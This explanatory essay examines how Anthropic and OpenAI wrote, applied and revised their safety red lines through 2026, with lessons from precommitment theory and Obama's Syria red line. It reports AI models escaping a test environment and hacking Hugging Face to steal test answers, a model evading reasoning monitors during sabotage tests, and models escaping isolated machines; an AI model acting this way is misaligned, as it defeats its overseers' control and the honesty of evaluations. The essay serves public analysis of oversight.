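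Anthropic has moved further from fixed tests. In October 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. It explained that preset tests could miss new dangers or be too cautious. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had a model at the present one. It now says it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model is far enough from the threshold.

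Some evidence supports Anthropic's view. OpenAI's o3 matched the best team of virologists on a written test, but in a laboratory trial, novices with 2025 language models did no better than novices without them. o3 would have crossed a red line tied to the written test, even though the trial detected no practical help to novices. But without a fixed test, a company decides what counts as crossing the line after it has seen the results. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible.

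The required responses are weaker than the phrase "red line" suggests. At the Critical level, OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development "until we have specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reading from 2025, notes that the company had not yet worked out those safeguards. Taken literally, the halt ends once OpenAI specifies the safeguards, although elsewhere the framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. OpenAI also expected in 2025 to update the framework before any model reached a Critical level. It rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, two weeks after announcing the update.

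Anthropic now separates what it will do from what it thinks everyone should do. If AI can automate AI research, it recommends that developers show, among other things, that not even a malicious chief executive could use the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that level is to fund ambitious security research, log and analyze all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment and publish reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. A company could carry out all of these substantial measures without pausing any of its AI work. The 2023 promise to pause remains only in narrower forms that depend on what competitors do.

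At both companies, the people who run the business also decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses some of the directors. Outside reviewers can publish criticism of Anthropic's risk reports but can't block a release. Litt also judged his own bet, but he had only $750 at stake.

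Anthropic has stricter rules on changing the text than OpenAI, because Anthropic's board must approve every change and the company publishes a log of changes. But neither company has to wait before a change takes effect, and Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it comes into force.

The log shows how much a small revision can matter. Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. The July version covers the case where AI speeds up research while other sources of progress decline. Suppose progress from other sources falls by half and AI doubles what is left. The overall pace is then unchanged, and Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, even though research would be going half as fast without AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is a fair argument, but it wasn't in the text before July,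 and Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### OpenAI's line for self-improvement

OpenAI's threshold for the same danger looks more exact. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research, as shown by either of two signs. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is that the model causes a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months".

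A fifth is a definite number, and anyone can measure weeks. But someone has to decide when a generation begins and ends. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies that the original step took about twenty. The public dates for o1 and o3 allow several answers:

| How one might time the step from o1 to o3 | Length | One fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Preview of o1 (September 2024) to announcement of o3 (December 2024) | 14 weeks | about 3 weeks |
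| Full release of o1 (December 2024) to release of o3 (April 2025) | 19 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| Preview of o1 to release of o3 | 31 weeks | about 6 weeks |

The middle row fits OpenAI's example best, but the threshold refers to progress in 2024 and most of that interval falls in 2025. Release dates also depend on marketing and safety testing. The dates when OpenAI finished training each model would measure research speed better, but outsiders can't check them.

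"Generational" and "equivalent" are harder still, because the framework has no scale on which a later improvement could equal the step from o1 to o3. A benchmark that separated those two models may be useless once newer ones get nearly every question right. To apply "causing", somebody must separate the model's contribution from the effects of more chips and more staff. OpenAI also doesn't specify whether an agent that is superhuman at running experiments but mediocre at choosing them would meet the leading indicator, or whether the comparison is with an average researcher or the best one.

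"Several months" leaves the most room for interpretation. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring fifteen months' worth of progress, and six months would bring two and a half years' worth. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years' worth of progress would occur before the lagging indicator is triggered. A safeguard that starts then may be too late, since OpenAI's stated worry is that rapid acceleration could outpace its ability to spot new risks. The leading indicator is supposed to give earlier warning, but it is vaguer.

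The critique contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two. The gap is larger than it sounds because the gains compound. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year of progress multiplies "effective" computing power, which counts both extra hardware and better algorithms, by nine. A year at double speed multiplies it by 9², or 81. A year at five times the speed would multiply it by 9⁵, or about 59,000.

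Anthropic's line requires progress to be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the speed-up, and likely that continuing the trend would bring greater acceleration. Anthropic would also count the line as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. That test is easier to picture than a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but nobody is likely to run it.

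The critique proposes replacing OpenAI's line with one that requires a halt when AI can succeed half the time at software tasks that would take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. METR already publishes figures of this kind, so the proposal would solve most of the wording problems. It might not solve the underlying problem, because nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation, as the AI Futures Project has admitted.

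OpenAI also has a lower threshold for self-improvement, called High. A model meets it if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Meeting the threshold triggers only tighter security. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had met it and that the Sol model released with it had not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credits the company for admitting that Astra had met the threshold "rather than dodging".

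OpenAI called Astra the first model at this level that it had deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached it earlier. OpenAI did not rate Astra as Critical for self-improvement. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but for self-improvement the headings list only tests for High and some "additional informational assessments". Readers therefore have no announced test that shows how close Astra came to Critical in self-improvement. According to the critique, self-improvement was also the only category in which OpenAI used no outside evaluators to assess an earlier model, GPT-5.5.

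### When a competitor goes first

A company may keep to its own red line and then watch a competitor release an equally dangerous model without safeguards. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its requirements in that case. It must first "rigorously confirm" what has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that lowering its safeguards does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
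- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the competitor's and shares information to support that claim.

When OpenAI added the clause in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under its earlier policy, it would not have released any model above medium risk. AI safety experts were divided over the changes, though several praised OpenAI for publishing them.

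The case for such a clause is that safeguards on one model achieve little if people can get the same help elsewhere. Somebody who wants to build a weapon will use an unprotected model, and the careful company will lose customers. Anthropic argues more broadly in its 2026 policy that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google DeepMind had written in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

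Putting the exception in writing also has some merit. If a company would relax its safeguards under competitive pressure anyway, it damages trust less by announcing the conditions beforehand. If those conditions are later met, relaxing the safeguards isn't moving the goalposts.

Anthropic used the argument to restructure its whole policy instead of adding an exception. It no longer promises to meet its industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it accepts stricter duties in two situations. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match or exceed those protections, and delay if necessary. Neither promise covers the case that seems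 most likely to cause trouble, in which several companies have similar capabilities and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but does not commit to it. If competitors' behavior is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

One objection is that these provisions let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If a rival's safeguards stopped 20% of attempts to misuse its model, OpenAI would satisfy its third condition by stopping 25%, even if its original standard required 99%. A third company with the same clause could then lower its standard too. OpenAI's first condition is supposed to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition while a competing product is already on sale.

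OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when deciding whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. The framework requires OpenAI to tell the public when it formally reduces its requirements, but is unclear about whether this duty also applies when the group finds weaker safeguards sufficient because the baseline has risen.

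The argument from competition works for misuse, because an attacker needs only one unprotected model, but not for accidents, because each careless developer adds to the risk. If two careless developers each have an independent 1% chance of losing control of a model and causing a disaster, the combined chance is about 2%, and either could cut it nearly in half by being careful. The danger from self-improvement is mostly of accidents, so a competitor's recklessness would be a poor reason for OpenAI to relax its requirements there. The clause nevertheless covers all three of OpenAI's categories without distinguishing between them.

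## What happened when AI models reached the red lines?

Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to apply a red line to one of their own models. Anthropic did so in May 2025, when it could no longer show that its newest model would give little help to someone making a weapon of mass destruction. OpenAI did so in August 2026 because of its Astra model's hacking ability. Both companies tightened their safeguards. They also revised their rules, or announced that they would, within two weeks of applying the red line.

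### Anthropic's first crossing

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised a pause if safeguards fell behind. It used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. The policy described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. When it released the third version of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to define the higher levels once it knew more about what such models could do.

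The first breaches that Anthropic reported were small. In October 2024, when it rewrote the policy for the first time, it listed several cases in which it had not met the letter of the old one. The list is still part of the version history that Anthropic (2026) keeps online:

- One round of tests finished three days after a three-month deadline.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as giving it several attempts.
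- In one area, the company had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin that the policy called for, which was based on a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and admitted that its methods could not support confident predictions about the safety margin. Few of the medical researchers who departed from their registered plans were as open about it. But Anthropic also relaxed the deadline it had missed, extending the testing interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush.

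Anthropic made a more important change on 14 May 2025, though it called the revision minor. Its ASL-3 security standard, which is meant to stop people from stealing a model, had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders, so an employee no longer had to be both to fall outside the standard. The standard would no longer cover a skilled engineer stealing the model for money, or an unsophisticated one working for a foreign government.

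Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, including stronger security and filters that block requests and answers about making weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold but could not rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. It did not have to pause because the safeguards were ready.

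Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher, objected that a company should not quietly lower a standard just before it has to meet it. In Anthropic's defense, the company dated the change and logged it publicly, and a skilled employee who already has access is among the hardest thieves to stop. But by 14 May Anthropic must have known a good deal about the model it would release the following week, so the edit looked much more suspicious than it would have six months earlier.

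Anthropic counts ASL-3 as a success for the policy. It says that the need to comply pushed it to develop better filters, that the costs were reasonable, and that some other companies have since built similar filters. Nobody can know what Anthropic would have built without the policy, but the safeguards were in place when the model came out.

### Ruling a capability in or out

A red line is only useful if people can tell which side of it a model is on. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it couldn't make a strong case from those tests that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials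 take so long that more powerful models are available before they end.

As with chess, passing a test is weaker evidence of the quality being tested once a machine can pass without it. Suppose a dangerous model would pass a biology test 99% of the time, and an observer initially thinks a new model has a 20% chance of being dangerous. At first, harmless models pass the test 5% of the time. A few years later, they answer biology questions well enough to pass 90% of the time.

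| | When few harmless models pass | When most harmless models pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model is dangerous if it passes | 83% | 22% |
| Chance that the model is dangerous if it fails | 0.3% | 2% |

In the later period, a failure would still be reassuring, but hardly any model fails, and a pass raises the observer's estimate only from 20% to 22%. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

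A company in that zone can wait for proof or act as though the model has crossed the line, as Anthropic did. With the numbers above, a company that always acted this way would be applying safeguards to a harmless model almost four times out of five. That is tolerable if the response is a filter, but much less so if it is a halt to development. The promise to pause became more burdensome as dangers became harder to rule out.

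Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed one of the policy's thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. It found that its own uncertainty made the case too weak to persuade them.

By early 2026 Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. If a model did cross the threshold, Anthropic's policy required it to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised when it released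 the previous model.

### The end of the promise to pause

Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Besides the ambiguity of the thresholds, it said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety and had come to care more about competitiveness and growth. It also said that the safeguards it had envisaged for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. As an example, it cited a report on protecting models from theft, in which the research organization RAND described its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

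Anthropic wrote that it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Openly repealing a promise is more honest than weakening it through easy definitions, but Anthropic could also have kept the demanding safeguards and paused if it could not meet them. It rejected this option because it thought a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe.

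Version 3 requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets out Anthropic's plans for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic describes as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe what the models can do, how they might cause harm and how well the safeguards work. They must also discuss any gap between Anthropic's practice and what it recommends for the whole industry. Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances, though none of Anthropic's models required this in February.

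The reports give outsiders more to examine than the old policy did. How useful Anthropic's goals are depends on how hard they are to meet. One of the first was to launch "moonshot" research projects on information security. On 2 April, 37 days after publishing the new policy, Anthropic announced that it had done so, and replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Starting a research project is much easier than making a model hard to steal, so meeting the first goal was weak evidence that the risk had fallen.

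Some critics objected mainly that Anthropic's employees had described the old policy as binding. In an October 2023 essay called *RSPs are pauses done right*, for example, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, argued that Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs) were a better route to a pause than calling for one immediately, because they set conditions for starting and ending it. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic would stop if the conditions for a pause were met.

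Anthropic answers that the policy was voluntary and "was always planned to be a living document". The company followed its procedure for amending the policy, and did so publicly, before any of its models had reached the higher levels. A rule that a company can amend may still bind it until the rule is changed, since staff can't ignore it in the meantime. But people who heard "binding" probably thought Anthropic would pause even when it no longer wanted to, which an amendable rule could not guarantee.

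Readers also asked whether version 3 still allowed a pause. In April Anthropic clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification did not restore the promise. Anthropic does not seem to object to pauses as such, since it called for a global pause in AI development in a June post, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

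### OpenAI's two rules

OpenAI did not face a comparable decision until 2026, and by then it had rewritten its rule once. In the first version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) scored each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after "mitigations", meaning safeguards. Only models "with a post-mitigation score of 'high' or below" could be developed further. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with a rule based on capability. If a model reached the Critical level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

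| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the level | Risk that remains after safeguards | Capability of the model, tested with almost no refusals |
| Critical level in cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Finds and exploits such flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or does the same as before with new kinds of attack |
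| When development may continue | If the score after safeguards is high or below | Once OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| When OpenAI may release the model | If the score after safeguards is medium or below | If safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Exception for safety work | Yes | None in the rule |

The same model could face different restrictions under the two rules. Suppose a model can break into almost anything, but good safeguards reduce its risk to High. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI could keep developing the model but could not release it. Under the 2025 rule, the model is Critical regardless of its safeguards, so OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate ones. It may then resume, and may release the model if it judges the remaining risk small enough.

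OpenAI's new version of the rule was also stricter in two ways. First, it made the Critical level easier to reach, because nobody could ever have shown that a model met the old standard of being able to exploit every software project in the world. Second, it fixed a weakness in the scoring. Under the 2023 rule, OpenAI planned to repeat its capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. A model that refused to answer would then look incapable, even though a determined user might get around the refusals. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" when dropping it.

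In other ways the older rule was stricter. It required mitigations to be in place by the time a model reached the critical level, whereas the new one required OpenAI to halt until it had specified them. The older rule also set a maximum post-mitigation score for release, while the new one relied on a judgment about whether safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI no longer calculates that score, so there is no way to know whether Astra would have met the older limit.

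### The Hugging Face incident

The first dispute about the Critical level concerned two other OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that they had escaped from a closed test environment and then broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Several AI safety experts thought this met OpenAI's definition of Critical, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" a Critical model, and asked whether OpenAI would put the required safeguards in place before going further.

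Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical. But he thought the wording might exclude these models, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones they used may not have included the most severe kind. That doubt affects only half of the definition. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Nobody had told these models to attack Hugging Face. It is still arguable whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether the attack was new in the required sense.

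OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the threshold and said it was conducting a thorough review. Two weeks later it said it had assessed Sol as High, not Critical. It has since called Astra the first model it has designated Critical, which implies that it did not give the unreleased system that rating either. OpenAI also said that its ordinary safeguards for released products would have prevented the incident. Under the 2025 rule, safeguards do not affect whether a model is Critical, though this may be a good argument about the risk to the public.

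### Astra

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that early test results and expert assessments of Astra meant "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". It reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and announced it the next day. Anthropic had reached much the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and weapons.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
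|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then allowed such work to resume case by case |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold, and announced a revision of the framework |
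| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The pauses were partial. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that some training and testing of Astra already met the new security rules and was continuing, while "a significant number" of other jobs remained paused. It prioritized moving safety research into the more secure systems. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for doing them well, and only to the latest models OpenAI intended to release.

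OpenAI's assessment of whether its models had reached the red line changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in less than four weeks. Standard tests were again of limited use. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on one public benchmark but might have seen some of the material in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from more recent software flaws and had experts try the model against well-defended software. Astra found previously unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

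Anthropic has had no such resolution for biology. To test hacking, testers can give a model a computer to attack, watch what it does and repeat the test within days. For biological weapons, they can only measure harmless parts of the task or watch novices practice on safe substitutes, and either result leaves room for doubt. A red line for biology may therefore leave a company in the zone of ambiguity for years, even if a similar red line is workable for hacking.

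### Did OpenAI do what its framework required?

OpenAI acted before the rule in its framework's table strictly required it to. The rule applies once a model has reached the Critical level, and OpenAI was still unsure whether its model had. It also told the public within a day. Axios suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

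OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and wrote that the security changes had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, regarded OpenAI's pause as a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models.

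OpenAI's actions are harder to reconcile with the words "halt further development". The rule has no exception for work that is secure enough, yet some training of Astra continued throughout August. Astra was already Critical before OpenAI finished testing it, so the company was probably developing a Critical model while that training continued. But if the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI specifies safeguards, the company could treat the halt as over for any work that complied with the controls it announced on 7 August.

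On that reading, the rule required little more than a list, which OpenAI could write on the same day. On a stricter reading, the safeguards had to meet "a Critical standard", but the framework gives examples of safeguards only for High models. On 1 September, four days after restarting its largest training run, OpenAI published its fullest account of what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve. The company may have written an internal standard before then, but outsiders had no dated text to compare its conduct against.

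OpenAI had expected to make an update before any model became Critical. The update was supposed to supply the missing standard, but it was unfinished when the company released Astra.

OpenAI decided to release Astra after judging that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The evidence was mixed. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of ten jailbreaks independently had an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 59% of the time. But OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company would restrict the model's strongest hacking abilities.

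OpenAI also found that Astra behaved better than Sol. It had built a test around the July incident to see whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried to in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. This is evidence about what the model is inclined to do, whereas the Critical level concerns what it is able to do. A company that relies on good behavior to make a Critical model safe also needs a way to notice when that behavior changes.

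OpenAI reported a setback in one of its main safeguards, which is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, the company admitted that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke fewer restrictions overall. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that the safeguards were as strong as a Critical model needs.

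Later events add to that doubt. OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August after tightening its controls on internet access. On 20 September, it stopped training and testing its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. That pause lasted until 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company then used its strongest models to attack its own defenses. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape from isolated machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

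It is also unclear how much the red line contributed to the slowdown. On 18 August, OpenAI described the two-week pause in the past tense and was already running smaller training jobs again. If the pause lasted the full two weeks, it must have begun by 4 August, at least two days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI says the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, and the September pause also followed an incident. The finding about Astra led to stricter monitoring and pauses in particular activities, but OpenAI's two broadest training pauses came after models had done something alarming, not simply because a test showed that they could.

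Overall, OpenAI's conduct fits the purpose of its rule better than it fits the wording. It slowed down, spent money on safeguards and published unwelcome findings. But it never fully halted development, and the rule was worded too loosely for critics to show that it had to.

### Revisions close to the crossing

Both companies changed their rules, or announced that they would, at about the time when the rules began to matter:

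| Revision | What was happening at the time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, 14 May 2025 | It activates that standard for the first time eight days later |
| Anthropic drops its general promise to pause, 24 February 2026 | Two weeks earlier, it admits that it can barely rule out automated AI research |
| OpenAI announces a revision of its framework, 18 August 2026 | Eleven days earlier, it announces that it cannot rule out a Critical level; two weeks later it confirms one |

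Companies may have an innocent reason to revise a threshold when a model gets near it. That is when they learn most about the threshold, because they don't have to run the tests, build the safeguards and read the exact wording until then. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 that its biology tests would stop being informative. OpenAI had said in advance that it would need to revise its policy text before a model reached the Critical level.

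But that is also when a company has the most to lose by keeping its word, which is the reason for writing a red line. The dates alone can't show which explanation is right. The direction of a change is better evidence. A company that was only learning would sometimes find its rule too lax, so it should tighten the text about as readily as it loosens it. OpenAI's 2025 edit made its Critical level easier to reach, and the company had no model near that level until more than a year later. Anthropic's two revisions in the table both reduced what it had to do. OpenAI tightened its practice in August 2026 but had not yet rewritten the commitment.

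For a change of criterion to be fair, it must also be possible to fail the new one. Anthropic's new policy partly meets this condition, since the company could miss a goal or publish a report late. The old promise could have required the company to stop training a model, but neither of these failures would.

### OpenAI's framework in November 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it wanted something that went beyond the framework. On 28 September it argued that a company should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI called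 this an "aspirational north star" and said that it was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, organizes the safeguards by stage:

- During research, OpenAI trains its models in isolated environments without a live internet connection, and its strongest models continually test those environments for weaknesses.
- Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment, and it then monitors the model's behavior closely.
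- When the public can use a model, OpenAI adds protections against misuse and misaligned behavior on a large scale.

A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the job automatically, and staff can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In August, OpenAI's monitoring system was supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and staff then had up to 30 more minutes to decide whether it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work.

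These controls avoid part of the problem that Anthropic and OpenAI ran into. A company that trains all its most advanced models offline doesn't first have to decide whether a particular model is Critical, so an ambiguous test result does less harm. But the controls govern how a company continues its work and don't settle when a model would be too dangerous to develop at all. OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels for its models in November.

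On 30 November, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for safety standards that AI companies would share. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". That limit would be a red line for the whole industry, and somebody would have to define it and find a way to measure it.

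## What could stop a company from reinterpreting its own red line?

A company usually writes a red line before the dangerous model exists, when it gives up almost nothing by promising to stop. It has to keep the promise later, when it owns the model and stopping would be expensive. Because the company can foresee the temptation to break its promise, it could in principle bind itself in advance so that it can't.

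In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster used Homer's Ulysses as his main example of precommitment. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering his ship onto the rocks, so he plugged his sailors' ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and ordered them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. The plan worked because other people controlled the ropes and could not hear him change his mind. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, the people who run the company decide whether a model has crossed the line, and the company can also rewrite the line.

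The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how people can bind themselves by arranging to lose something if they break a promise. In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer and $16,000 to anyone else. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000. Paying even $17,000 for the house would then cost him $22,000 in total, more than it is worth to him, so the seller can believe his refusal to pay more than $16,000. Without the bet, the seller would expect him to give way.

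Ulysses feared that he would lose his judgment, but a planner whose judgment stays sound can also have reason to break a commitment. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott called this problem time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Suppose a government wants nobody to live on a flood plain and announces that it will never build dams there. Once people have built houses, the best policy is to protect them. People can foresee this, so they build anyway. The government makes a reasonable decision each time and still ends up with the houses it wanted to prevent.

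A company whose model reaches a red line may be in a similar position. These invented figures show its expected profit over the next year, in millions of dollars, if it has made no binding promise:

| | Rival stops too | Rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Company stops | 800 | 200 |
| Company carries on | 1,000 | 600 |

Carrying on earns the company an extra $200 million if the rival stops and an extra $400 million if it doesn't. If the rival faces the same figures, both will carry on and earn $600 million each, although each would earn $800 million if both stopped. The table also leaves out the harm to everybody else, which the red line is meant to prevent.

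When the company made the promise, the expected cost would have looked low because it thought it would probably never have to stop. The trust of customers, staff and regulators might have been worth more than that cost. By the time the company reaches the line, it has already had much of that benefit. It would then keep the promise for financial reasons alone only if it expected a penalty of more than $400 million for breaking it.

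### The red line in Syria

Governments have trouble keeping such promises too. On August 20, 2012, President Barack Obama said that his red line in Syria's civil war was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". He said that crossing it would change his calculus, but he didn't specify how many weapons would count or what he would do.

In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syria's government had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, killing an estimated 100 to 150 people. It responded by promising military support to the rebels. On August 21 a sarin attack hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, and the US government put the death toll at 1,429. Obama decided on military strikes but asked Congress to approve them first. Before Congress voted, Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and Obama put the strikes on hold. By mid-2014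 Syria had handed over the 1,300 tons of chemicals it had declared.

Critics said Obama had broken his promise, while his defenders argued that the threat had removed more weapons than bombing could have. But Syria had not declared everything under the agreement, and its forces used sarin again in April 2017. They also attacked people with chlorine, which Syria had been able to keep because it has many ordinary uses, though using it as a weapon is illegal.

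In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling compared probing a limit to the behavior of a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades deeper, and before long the parent is calling to him not to swim out of sight. The political scientist Dan Altman found similar behavior between states in *Advancing without Attacking* (2018). States look for red lines that are vague, incomplete or hard to verify, and take what they can without clearly crossing them. A company with its own red line is both the child and the parent, because it tests the limit and also decides whether it has gone too far.

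Political scientists have also studied whether leaders are punished for breaking their word. James Fearon argued in 1994 that public threats are believable because a leader who backs down suffers at home, a penalty he called an audience cost. Michael Tomz tested this in a survey experiment, published in 2007, in which Americans read about a president who let one country invade another. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher when the president had first threatened to intervene than when he had stayed out from the beginning.

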